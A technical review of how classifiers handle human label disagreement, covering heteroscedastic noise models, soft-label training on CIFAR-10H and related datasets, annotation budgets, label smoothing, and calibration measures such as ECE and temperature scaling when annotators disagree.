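*Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* (2023) introduced HET-XL, another way to limit the size of the covariance matrix. HET-XL adds the noise to the internal features just before the class scores are computed (*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, 2024), so the matrix's size depends on the number of features instead of the number of classes.

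### Accuracy gains and their causes

The table gives the results Collier and colleagues reported in 2021. ImageNet and WebVision have the same 1,000 classes, but WebVision's training labels come automatically from text on web pages. JFT is a Google dataset of 300 million images. The scores for ImageNet-21k and JFT are average precision, because their images can have several labels.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | WebVision accuracy | ImageNet-21k average precision | JFT average precision |
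|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7% | 76.1% | 45.9% | 63.1% |
| Independent noise for each class | 78.7% | 76.2% | 46.8% | 64.1% |
| Correlated noise | 79.3% | 76.6% | 47.0% | 64.7% |

The full method gained 2.6 percentage points on ImageNet, of which 2.0 came from independent noise. It gained 1.1 points on ImageNet-21k, and this gain depended on the temperature τ. At τ = 1, independent noise gave no improvement on ImageNet-21k or JFT.

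The additional parameters explain little of the gain on ImageNet, since a standard network enlarged to the same size reached 77.1%. Two other controls leave more doubt about whether modelling the noise helps. ImageNet photos often contain several objects but have only one label. When Collier and colleagues replaced a standard network's softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, it reached 78.2%, recovering 1.5 of the 2.6 points. Making the same change to the noise model brought no significant further gain, which suggests that both methods address much the same problem.

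The other control varied the number of noise samples. Accuracy was 79.3% with 10,000 samples and still 78.5% with one. With one sample there is no averaging, so random noise in the scores raises the expected cross-entropy, and training favours less noise. Much of the gain may therefore come from something other than averaging, such as random noise regularising the model during training.

The gain was also smallest on WebVision, where one might expect a model of label noise to help most. The researchers used a different network there, so the comparison is not exact. The gain was larger, 1.6 points, when they tested the WebVision models on ImageNet's validation photos.

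The noise model may improve the features a network learns as well as its final predictions. Collier and colleagues trained networks with a noise layer on JFT, removed the layer, and retrained the networks on 19 other datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. Their average score was 71.3, compared with 70.5 for networks that never had a noise layer.

*Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* (2023) reports that HET-XL improved the precision of the top prediction on the large JFT dataset by 2.3% over the 2021 method, while adding about one-ninth as many parameters. It also needed no temperature tuning in large-scale settings. In a model that matches images with text and was not trained on ImageNet labels, it raised ImageNet accuracy only from 85.29% to 85.56%. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation* (2025) uses a noise model with a separate variance for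 each input and class on satellite data.

A noise level learned from labelled photos gives little information about images unlike any in the training data. To address this, Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, add a second source of uncertainty, which grows with an image's distance from the training examples. They report that the combined model does better than either component alone on some datasets of corrupted or unusual images, but describe it as less useful for familiar images when noise levels vary little between them.

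### What the noise term adds to a softmax

For a single instance, a softmax without the noise term can exactly reproduce any label distribution in which every class has a nonzero probability, using scores equal to log π_c(x). In the two-class example, a standard classifier could give the sharp photo a lead of 3.89 and the blurred photo a lead of 0.41, and would predict the same 98% and 60%. The recorded labels depend only on these probabilities, so they can't be used to tell whether a 60/40 photo has a small lead with little noise or a larger lead with more noise.

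What differs is how easily a network can represent a pattern across many instances. Suppose that the last layer receives two features, c, which is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and b, which is 0 for sharp photos and 1 for blurred ones. The correct answer should have a probability of 98% on sharp photos and 60% on blurred ones. A standard last layer computes the lead of "cat" as

w₀ + w₁c + w₂b

Changing c from −1 to 1 raises this lead by 2w₁, whether or not the photo is blurred. But the correct probabilities require a rise of 7.78 for sharp photos and 0.81 for blurred ones, so no choice of weights can produce both. Blur can shift predictions towards "cat" or towards "dog", but it cannot move the predictions for c = −1 and c = 1 both towards 50%. With a noise term, the layer can set the average lead to c and its standard deviation to 0.49 + 3.46b, which gives the right probabilities in all four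 cases.

With enough data and flexibility, a standard deep network can learn the same probabilities without a noise term, because its earlier layers can compute a feature that combines c and b. The noise term makes this pattern easier to represent, which may help when data are limited.

The noise model is compatible with both readings of disagreement. On the hidden-label reading, the average scores identify the clean label and the noise accounts for annotators' mistakes. On the distribution reading, the averaged probabilities estimate π(x). With more than two classes, the average scores and the averaged probabilities can favour different classes. Suppose class A has a score of exactly 1, while B and C have average scores of 0 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. A has the highest average score, but after noise is added it has the highest score only 29% of the time, compared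 with 35% each for B and C. Cross-entropy fits the averaged probabilities to the labels, so the class with the highest average score is not guaranteed to be the clean label.

### Learned covariances and human confusions

Collier and colleagues averaged the learned covariance matrices over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and listed the ten pairs of classes, out of almost 500,000, with the largest absolute covariances. All ten make sense. They include partridge and ruffed grouse, screen and monitor, standard and miniature schnauzer, and tennis ball and racket. Some pairs reflect the list of classes more than the photos, since ImageNet has both a "missile" class and a "projectile, missile" class.

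The researchers also looked at 3,565 images that the noise model classified correctly and a standard network did not. The class that the standard network wrongly chose tended to have an unusually large covariance with the correct class, which shows that the covariances reflect which classes a network confuses. This is only indirect evidence of which classes people confuse, because the comparison does not use labels from several annotators for the same image.

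The sign of a covariance is harder to interpret. Partridge and ruffed grouse have a covariance of −0.46, while the two schnauzers have one of 0.27, although both are pairs of similar animals. One reason is that adding the same random number to every class's score changes every covariance but never changes which class wins. The labels therefore cannot determine whether a covariance is positive or negative. They provide information only about the noise in differences between scores, which has a variance of

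Σ_ii + Σ_jj − 2Σ_ij

for classes i and j. A comparison with human confusions would need to use these differences, or the predicted probabilities themselves.

It is also uncertain how much the covariances matter for prediction. They added 0.6 points on ImageNet in the 2021 experiments. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) replaces sampling with an approximate formula that does not depend on the covariances between classes, so it keeps only the variances.

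In direct comparisons, model uncertainty only partly matches human disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested eight standard pretrained models on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a dataset of facial expressions with several labels per image. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, and measuring the disagreement among several models raised the correlation only modestly. These models had no noise term, so the result does not show whether adding one would help.

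## Training on label distributions instead of votes

A model with a noise term has to infer from single labels which instances are ambiguous. With several labels per instance, researchers can estimate the ambiguity and include it in the training target.

Suppose that ten annotators label a blurred photo, and six choose "cat" and four choose "dog". There are four common ways to use their answers:

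- The vote label keeps one example, labelled "cat".
- Separate labels turn the photo into ten examples, six labelled "cat" and four labelled "dog".
- The soft label keeps one example, with a target of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog".
- Per-annotator outputs make the model predict each annotator's answer separately.

### Gradients and the variance of the target

For a softmax classifier, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the score of category c is

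f_c − t_c

where f_c is the predicted probability and t_c is the target. A "cat" label gives a gradient of f − 1 for the "cat" score, and a "dog" label gives f − 0. The average over the ten separate labels is f − 0.6, exactly the gradient of the soft label. The two methods agree for any set of m labels because the cross-entropy is linear in the target:

(1/m) × Σ_j (−log f_{y_j}) = −Σ_c π̂_c log f_c

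Here y_j is annotator j's label and π̂_c is the share of annotators who chose category c. The vote label gives a gradient of f − 1. When the model predicts 0.6, the soft label no longer changes the score, but the vote label keeps raising it until the prediction reaches 1.

Training on separate labels can still produce a different model from training on soft labels. A photo with ten separate labels counts ten times as much as a photo with one, unless the loss is divided by the number of labels. Training in small batches also adds randomness, because the network may see only one of a photo's ten labels in a given step. If six of those labels are "cat" and four are "dog", their effects cancel on average when the network predicts "cat" with probability 0.6, but not in each step. Peterson and colleagues suggest that this randomness could act as regularisation.

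The target also depends on which annotators happened to answer. The table shows how much it varies for a photo with a true 60/40 split.

| Labels per photo | Variance of the soft label | Average of the vote label | Variance of the vote label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.65 | 0.228 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.68 | 0.217 |
| 11 | 0.022 | 0.75 | 0.186 |
| 101 | 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.020 |

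The variance of the soft label is 0.24/m, so it falls quickly as annotators are added. The vote label varies almost as much with five annotators as with one, and it becomes stable only as the probability of a "cat" majority approaches 100%. If the aim is to predict π(x), the vote label's average squared error starts at 0.24 with one annotator and never falls below 0.16, however many people vote. On the hidden-label reading, however, a vote that settles on "cat" is an improvement whenever the animal is a cat.

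### One output per annotator

A soft label discards who gave which answer. Xu and Jurgens describe two kinds of model that keep this information. In one kind, a shared network computes features of the instance, and each annotator has a separate final layer that predicts that annotator's label. Training minimises

Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ A_i} loss(y_ij, p^(j)(y | x_i))

where A_i is the set of annotators who labelled instance i, and p^(j) is the output for annotator j. Suppose that Ana calls every blurred animal a cat and Ben calls every one a dog. A model trained on soft labels can learn only that the split is 50/50. With separate outputs, it can learn that Ana will say "cat" and Ben will say "dog", and the average of the two outputs is still 50/50.

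These layers need a lot of data from each person. Each CIFAR-10H participant labelled 200 images, but a final layer that maps 512 features to ten categories has 5,130 parameters. The other kind of model therefore represents each annotator with an embedding, a short list of learned numbers, and uses the same final layers for everyone. According to Xu and Jurgens, this approach can handle thousands of annotators who each gave few labels. One such system, Jury Learning, also uses annotators' demographic attributes and lets its user choose the make-up of a simulated jury.

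Modelling annotators in more detail does not always improve predictions. Xu and Jurgens caution that group identity does not reliably predict how an individual will answer, and that modelling it may bring limited gains. In Gantt and colleagues' language inference experiments, a constant shift for each annotator worked about as well as a separate layer for each. Per-annotator outputs help most when the same people disagree in the same way across many items, and help little when each person's answer is nearly random, as it may be for a blurred photo.

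### The CIFAR-10H training experiment

In 2019, Peterson and colleagues tested whether the human label distributions in CIFAR-10H make better training targets than the original labels. CIFAR-10H covers the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10's standard test set, so they trained on those images and tested on the 50,000 images in the standard training set. They trained eight types of convolutional network with each kind of label, using ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the 10,000 images into ten parts and trains ten copies of the network, each leaving out a different part.

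They also used test sets that were progressively less like the training photos. The most distant, ImageNet-Far, contains related animals and objects, such as gazelles in the "deer" category and zebras in the "horse" category. The table shows scores averaged over the eight networks, using a single correct label for each image.

| Test photos | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, human soft labels | Cross-entropy, original labels | Cross-entropy, human soft labels |
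|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Human soft labels improved accuracy and cross-entropy for every network on every test set. The accuracy gains were small. The cross-entropy gains were larger and came mainly from lower confidence in wrong answers, while the networks were only slightly less confident when they were right.

Any target that discourages extreme probabilities might have a similar effect, so Peterson and colleagues ran a second experiment with other soft labels. They first trained the networks on CIFAR-10's usual 50,000 training images, then fine-tuned them on the CIFAR-10H images. One alternative gave each image the average human distribution for its category. Another, mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions. The researchers also drew a new hard label for each image from its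 human distribution every time the network saw it. The results for one network, DenseNet, are below.

| Labels used for fine-tuning | Cross-entropy, human labels | Cross-entropy, original labels | Cross-entropy, new photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Original labels | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Mixup of original labels | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Average human labels for each category | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
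| Human soft labels for each photo | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Hard labels drawn from the human distribution | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Networks trained on label distributions for individual photos predicted people's answers best, whether training used the whole distribution or one sampled label at a time. This is consistent with the two methods having the same expected gradient. Mixup achieved most of the improvement on DenseNet without any human soft labels, but on PyramidNet it reduced the cross-entropy with human labels only from 0.51 to 0.49, compared with 0.28 for human soft labels. However, fine-tuning DenseNet on human soft labels gave a slightly worse cross-entropy with the original labels (0.17) than fine-tuning on the original labels themselves (0.14).

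The last tests used adversarial attacks, small changes to an image designed to make a classifier fail. The Fast Gradient Sign Method changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. Under this attack, networks fine-tuned on human labels had about half the cross-entropy of those fine-tuned on the original labels. Accuracy was higher with human labels for five of the eight networks, lower for two and the same for one.

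The lower cross-entropy makes the gain in robustness look larger than it is. For one network, VGG, cross-entropy fell from 7.9 to 4.1, which corresponds to raising the typical probability of the correct category from 0.04% to 1.7%. Both probabilities are too low for the network to choose the right answer, and its accuracy rose only from 7% with the original labels to 8% with human labels. A stronger attack, which alters the images repeatedly, reduced accuracy to 0% for the networks trained on the original labels and 1% for those trained on human labels.

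### Relabelling and softness

The 2019 experiment compared human soft labels with the original labels. The soft labels express uncertainty, but they also come from new answers, which can correct a wrong label. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) adds a third target, the majority vote of the new annotators, to separate the two effects.

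In one study, 480 people relabeled handwritten digits from MNIST and artificial ones from Ambiguous-MNIST, with an average of six annotators per image. For each image, they answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether it could show each of the ten digits. In one version of the soft label, "yes" counts as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5. The researchers rescale each person's scores for an image to add up to 1, then average them over the annotators.

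The table gives results for LeNet, the most capable of the three small networks tested, on images where the new annotators disagreed. Accuracy is measured against their majority label, and divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human label distribution to the prediction.

| Training target | Accuracy, MNIST | Divergence, MNIST | Accuracy, Ambiguous-MNIST | Divergence, Ambiguous-MNIST |
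|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| Vote of the new annotators | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Soft label from the new annotators | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |

New annotation changed the most popular label on only about 3% of the MNIST images, and relabelling alone did not improve accuracy. On Ambiguous-MNIST, new annotation changed the most popular label on about 33% of the images. For the images on which the new annotators all agreed, switching to the most popular new label raised accuracy from 77.7% to 92.5%, and switching from that to the soft label added another 4 points. Someone who compared soft labels only with the original labels might have credited the whole 19-point gain to soft labels.

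Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that soft labels mainly help models match human uncertainty, and that six labels per image are enough for this. But they did not vary the number of labels, and each of their annotators judged all ten digits, which provides more information than a single click. Their result shows that six careful annotators can produce a useful gain, but not how much larger the gain would be with fifty.

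Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, also compared soft labels with votes from the same annotators. They trained small classifiers on features from large, frozen pretrained models. The datasets were 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to cover all levels of disagreement, the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI, and POPQUORN, a set of texts rated for politeness.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Accuracy, vote | Accuracy, soft label | Divergence, vote | Divergence, soft label |
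|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H selection | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Soft labels reduced the divergence by 32% for the images, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for POPQUORN, but raised accuracy only on ChaosNLI. The paper gives 32% as the average reduction, but its results imply about 20%. The uncertainty of the predictions also followed human disagreement more closely. On ChaosNLI, its correlation with the entropy of the human labels rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

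Later work therefore supports the 2019 finding that soft labels improve predicted probabilities, but gives less support to the idea that they generally make classifiers more accurate.

### Comparing 14 training methods

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent comparison, covering 14 training methods, six datasets and six evaluation measures. Training on separate labels or on soft labels performed best across the measures. Both outperformed methods that directly optimise new measures of agreement with the human distribution, so replacing cross-entropy with a more specialised objective brought no advantage.

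Kurniawan and colleagues based the new measures on fuzzy set theory, in which an item can belong partly to a category. The overlap between two degrees of membership is usually the smaller of the two. If 60% of annotators say "cat" and the rest say "dog", and a model predicts 80% "cat" and 20% "dog", the overlap is 0.6 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", or 0.8 in total. They recommend one of these measures, a soft version of the F1 score, as among the best for data with human disagreement.

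*Learning from Disagreement*, an earlier survey by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, compared training methods across language and vision datasets. One of its main conclusions is that which method performs best can depend on the evaluation measure. Where each item had many judgements from good annotators, soft labels outperformed both votes and expert labels, even when the researchers scored only the top answer. On other datasets, combining expert labels with soft labels generally gave the most accurate top answers.

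One way to combine an expert's label with the annotators' label distribution is to add the two losses. If the expert says "cat" and annotators split 60/40 in favor of "cat", giving both losses equal weight is the same as training on a target of 80% "cat". Adding the expert's loss makes sense on the hidden-label reading, because the expert's answer is additional evidence about the animal, but on the distribution reading it moves the target away from π(x).

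The training target may also affect how fair a model is across groups. *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) found that methods that preserve disagreement can produce fairer models than training on votes, but only in certain configurations.

### Asking each annotator for probabilities

If every annotator is 51% sure a photo shows a cat and 49% sure it shows a dog, they will all click "cat", and the dataset will record complete agreement. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) uses this example to argue for asking annotators how sure they are.

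To build the CIFAR-10S dataset, researchers recruited 248 people to label 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-10H participants had disagreed about most of these images. Annotators gave the most probable category and its probability, could do the same for a second category, and marked any categories that were definitely wrong. If someone gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers divided the remaining 10% among the categories that the person had not ruled out. The dataset has about six such answers per image.

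The average of these answers can differ from π(x). In the 51/49 example, π(x) for a task with a single click is 100% "cat", while the average stated probability is 51%. The instructions also asked annotators to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond, which blurred the distinction.

Collins and colleagues then trained three types of network on 7,000 images, changing the labels of only 900. They scored the networks on 3,000 other CIFAR-10H images.

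| Labels for the 900 images | Cross-entropy with human labels |
|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 2.03 |
| Equal probability for all ten categories | 1.60 |
| CIFAR-10H soft labels, about 51 annotators | 1.33 |
| CIFAR-10S soft labels, about six annotators | 1.37 |

Six people who stated probabilities were about as useful as 51 who each clicked one category. But labels with no information about the images produced about 60% of the improvement, so much of it came from making the networks less confident. Training on one annotator's answer at a time reduced the cross-entropy slightly further, to 1.28 for CIFAR-10S and 1.29 for CIFAR-10H.

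CIFAR-10S used fewer annotators per image than CIFAR-10H but took more of their time overall. A CIFAR-10S answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10H click, so six answers took 192 seconds per image, while 51 clicks took about 92. Asking each annotator for less information may be more efficient. When the researchers kept only each person's two most probable categories and weighted them equally, the cross-entropy was 1.30 instead of 1.28, a difference well within the margin of error, and they estimated that these simpler answers would take 77 seconds per image. Asking annotators to state probabilities makes most sense when qualified annotators are scarce, as in medicine, and each one can take longer over a case.

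### More labels or more instances

On a fixed budget, labelling more examples means labelling each one fewer times. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) frames this trade-off as a choice between 12,000 examples with one label each and 4,000 examples with a vote of three labels each.

Suppose that a model has to learn the average probability of "cat" in a group of similar photos. Let the true probability vary between the photos with variance τ², and let v be the average variance of a single label for a given photo. With B labels in total and m labels per photo, the variance of the estimated average is

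(τ² × m + v) / B

The error is lowest with one label per photo (m = 1) whenever the photos have different label probabilities. Labeling a new photo gives information about both the group and the annotators, while relabeling the same photo gives information only about the annotators. If half the photos have a "cat" probability of 0.8 and half have 0.4, then τ² is 0.04 and v is 0.2. With 300 labels, the typical error is 0.028 with one label per photo, 0.033 with three and 0.045 with ten.

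The calculation assumes that new photos are free. If obtaining a photo costs as much as k labels, the best number of labels per photo is √(v × k / τ²). In the example, a photo that costs as much as five labels should get five labels. Repeated labels are therefore more worthwhile for scarce medical scans than for images from the web.

Repeated labels also have uses that this calculation leaves out. On the hidden-label reading, a majority vote of three annotators reduces a 20% error rate to about 10%, which can matter for a network that memorises its labels. Estimating annotators' error rates requires several people to label the same items. Comparing predictions with π(x) for individual instances, and not only for groups, requires test data with many labels per instance.

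The experimental evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compared ways to divide a fixed number of labels among queries when training a search system, from one relevant passage for every query to four for a quarter of the queries. The system ranked the top results best when trained on more queries with fewer passages per query. But a language model supplied the labels, and the labels for each query marked different passages rather than repeating a judgement of the same one.

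*Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice* (2023) studied repeated labels in object detection, where annotators draw boxes around objects. It concluded that repeated labels do not always bring a significant advantage but could help when the budget is tight. On chest X-rays, where annotators often disagreed, performance improved as the total budget grew.

*Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposes distributing labels unevenly within the same budget, with many for some examples and one or none for others. Peterson and colleagues suggest a similar saving for CIFAR-10H, where disagreement is concentrated in a minority of the images. Disagreement between the first two annotators should not be the only criterion for collecting more labels, because two people often agree on an ambiguous photo by chance.

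### Label smoothing and teacher models

Label smoothing and teacher models provide soft labels without extra annotators. If there are two categories and smoothing spreads 20% of a "cat" label equally over both, the target is 90% "cat", whether annotators split 98/2 or 60/40.

Label smoothing can still remove much of the harm from overconfidence. Suppose half the photos in a collection have a 98/2 label split, half have a 60/40 split, and the vote label is "cat" for all of them. A model that predicts "cat" with 99.9% probability for every photo has an average expected cross-entropy of 1.45. Predicting 90% for every photo reduces it to 0.57, and predicting the correct distributions reduces it to 0.39. Smoothing achieves about 83% of the possible improvement, although the model still gives both kinds of photo the same prediction.

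Label smoothing can replace human soft labels when the aim is only to avoid extreme predictions on average, as can adjusting a finished model's probabilities. But smoothing is not a substitute when users need to know which instances are ambiguous or which categories people confuse. Pavlovic and colleagues cite evidence that smoothing makes a model's confidence a worse guide to when it should abstain, because confidence stays too high on examples the model fits poorly. They also report, as a preliminary observation, that their own models trained on human soft labels seemed less confident on such examples.

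A teacher model is a trained classifier whose probabilities become the soft labels for another model, the student. If the teacher's probabilities equal π(x), the student receives the same gradient as it would from unlimited human labels. A teacher trained on separate or soft labels from a well-annotated sample could therefore supply soft labels for similar instances that have few human labels. If the teacher is trained on votes instead, it will tend to be overconfident where annotators disagree and to pass that overconfidence on to the student.

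Peterson and colleagues tested how well a group of potential teacher networks predicted human labels. The averaged predictions of eight networks trained only on the original labels had a cross-entropy of 0.41 with the human distributions, compared with 0.32 for a DenseNet fine-tuned on human soft labels. They did not train a student on the averaged predictions, so the comparison shows only that those predictions estimated human answers less accurately than the DenseNet's did.

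Ambiguous-MNIST provides a more direct test, using images that blend two digits and labels taken from an existing classifier's probabilities. On images that divided the new human annotators, LeNet reached 88% accuracy against these labels but matched the human vote only 56% of the time. In a slightly larger version of the simplest network, the correlation between the model's confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure was −0.72 after training on human soft labels, −0.38 after training on votes and −0.10 after training on the classifier's labels. Pavlovic and colleagues caution that this result applies to one way of generating labels and that better methods might come closer to human judgement.

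Language models have a similar limitation when used as teachers. Li and colleagues obtained estimates from 32 models on ChaosNLI. These could improve on a single human label per item, but they would be a poor replacement for fifty labels.

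## Calibration when annotators disagree

A team that cannot retrain its model on label distributions can still adjust the finished model's probabilities. Making the adjustment and checking whether it worked both require held-out labels. Researchers usually use majority-vote labels for both, which can make a model look well calibrated even when its confidence does not match the split among annotators.

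### Expected calibration error and temperature scaling

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort N predictions into M bins by confidence, which is the probability that the classifier gives to its top category:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. If the predictions in a bin have an average confidence of 90% but only 70% are correct, the gap is 20 percentage points. If that bin holds a tenth of all predictions, it adds 2 points to the ECE.

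Temperature scaling is a common way to reduce this error. It divides the network's score z_c for each category by the same positive number T before the softmax:

f_c(x) = exp(z_c / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. With two categories, a prediction of 98% becomes 87.5% at T = 2 and 99.96% at T = 0.5. The order of the categories never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Researchers usually choose the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on held-out instances, where y_i is the recorded label of instance i:

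−(1/n) × Σ_i log f_{y_i}(x_i)

### The oracle paradox

Suppose a classifier predicts every photo's label distribution exactly. For blurred photos that annotators split 60/40, it gives "cat" a probability of 60%. If enough people vote on each photo, the majority-vote label is always "cat", so the classifier is right every time with a confidence of only 60%. Its ECE on these photos is 40%. For sharp photos split 98/2, the ECE is 2%, and in a collection with equal numbers of both, it is 21%. A classifier that gave "cat" a probability of 100% for every photo would have an ECE of zero.

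Baan and colleagues identified this problem and demonstrated it on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. An oracle that predicted each item's observed label distribution had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on ordinary SNLI labels, had an ECE of 0.14, although it disagreed with the majority on 26% of the items. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03. The oracle also ranked last on a variant of ECE that is computed separately for each category's probability.

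The oracle predicts the distribution of annotators' answers exactly, so its top label is always the majority label, and its ECE is the average share of annotators who chose a different one. Its ECE therefore rises as annotators disagree more, even though its predictions remain perfect. A model that always picks the majority label can reach an ECE of zero only by being certain of every answer.

### Comparing each prediction with its own labels

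Baan and colleagues propose comparing each prediction with the labels of the same instance. They define three measures, in which π̂(x) is the distribution estimated from the annotators and H is entropy:

- The entropy error, EntCE(x) = H(f(x)) − H(π̂(x)), is negative when the model is more certain than people are.
- The ranking score, RankCS, is the share of instances on which the model puts all the categories in the same order as the annotators.
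- The distribution error, DistCE(x) = ½ Σ_c |f_c(x) − π̂_c(x)|, is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

If 60% of annotators label a photo "cat" and 40% label it "dog", a model that predicts 40% "cat" and 60% "dog" has an entropy error of zero, because entropy does not depend on which category has which probability. But the model ranks the categories in the wrong order, and its distribution error is 0.2. A prediction of 80% "cat" and 20% "dog" ranks them correctly and has the same distribution error, but its entropy error is −0.17.

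The table gives the results on ChaosNLI.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of the entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Average distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the ECE but only about 15% of the distribution error. It left fewer items with very large errors, but also fewer with almost none. The average entropy error went from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain. These results are a best case for ECE because the researchers chose the temperature (2.0) that gave the lowest ECE on the test items.

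The averages show how a model can have both a low ECE and a large distribution error. The scaled model's ECE of 0.03 means that its average confidence must be within 3 points of its 74% accuracy. The majority label received 75% of the votes on average. The model's average confidence was therefore close to the annotators' average agreement, but the items it was confident about were often not the ones annotators agreed on.

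Baan and colleagues built two human predictors from 20 randomly chosen votes per item to judge what error a good model could achieve. They compared how each predictor's distribution errors, and RoBERTa's, were spread over the items. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two human predictors was 0.004, while that from a human predictor to RoBERTa was 0.69 before temperature scaling and 0.61 after. The 20 votes came from the same 100 used as the reference, which slightly favours the human predictors, but this overlap cannot explain such a large gap.

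These measures need many labels per instance. Baan and colleagues describe the distribution error as a proper scoring rule, but it is not one when each instance has a single label. For a photo that 60% of annotators label "cat", a correct prediction of 60% would then have an average error of 0.48, while a prediction of 100% would have a lower error of 0.40. Baan and colleagues also acknowledge that one population's answers are not universally correct and may combine groups with different views.

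Later work has taken up the criticism. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) describes the problem as confusing a model's confidence with variation among people. For their handwritten digits, Pavlovic and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Brier score instead of ECE, because ECE considers only the top category.

### Calibrating to votes or to sampled labels

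Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep ECE but change the labels. They draw one label for each instance from its label distribution π(x), compute the ECE, and average it over 100 such rounds. The oracle's 60% predictions then match the drawn label about 60% of the time, so its ECE is close to zero, apart from sampling error. Tao and colleagues call the drawn label the "true label", but under the hidden-label reading a draw from π(x) would not count as the correct answer.

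They also argue that vote labels make the fitted temperature too low. On some instances, the network favours the majority label with a confidence higher than the share of annotators who chose it. If the recorded label is the vote, lowering T always reduces the loss on these instances, because it moves the confidence towards 100%. If the labels follow π(x), the loss is lowest when the confidence equals the annotators' share, which requires a higher T. Because a single temperature is fitted to the whole dataset, replacing votes with label distributions raises it.

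Suppose a network gives "cat" 99.9% for every photo in the half-sharp, half-blurred collection, and every vote label is "cat". Lowering the temperature always reduces the loss against the vote labels, so the fitted temperature falls towards zero and the confidence rises towards 100%. If the labels are instead drawn from single annotators, 79% are "cat", and the best temperature is about 5.2, which reduces the network's confidence to 79%.

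Tao and colleagues demonstrated the effect with artificial points in three clusters. Annotators all agree on the outer two, but in the middle cluster 70% choose one category and 30% another. The researchers trained a small network on vote labels and then fitted its temperature to votes, which gave T = 0.62 and made the network more confident. ECE against votes fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while ECE against sampled labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other common adjustments, Platt scaling and histogram binning, also lowered ECE against votes and raised ECE against sampled labels to about 9.7%. Most of the remaining error was in the middle cluster. All three adjustments would have appeared to work if checked only against votes.

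They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the error of a model calibrated to votes does not decrease as the entropy of annotators' labels rises. The main assumption is that the model's confidence is about the same at every level of disagreement. In tests on CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, the gap between the model's confidence and the annotators' share grew steadily with entropy. On ChaosNLI, the gap ranged from 19 to 25 points.

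### Why one random label is enough

For CIFAR-10H, Tao and colleagues used 5,000 images to fit the temperature and 5,000 to evaluate it. When they fitted the temperature of a ResNet-50 image network to voted labels, it was 2.03, and the network's ECE against sampled labels was 4.29%. When they instead used one randomly chosen annotation per image, the temperature rose to about 3.17 and the ECE fell to about 1.5%. Using all of the roughly 51 annotations per image made almost no further difference.

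A single random label per image works because it is right on average, so over many images the loss is lowest near the same temperature as with the full distributions. Individual labels are very noisy, but temperature scaling estimates only one number from thousands of images. With 5,000 images, the share of random labels that match the network's answers has a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points. In the experiments, about 250 images were enough to bring the ECE below 2%.

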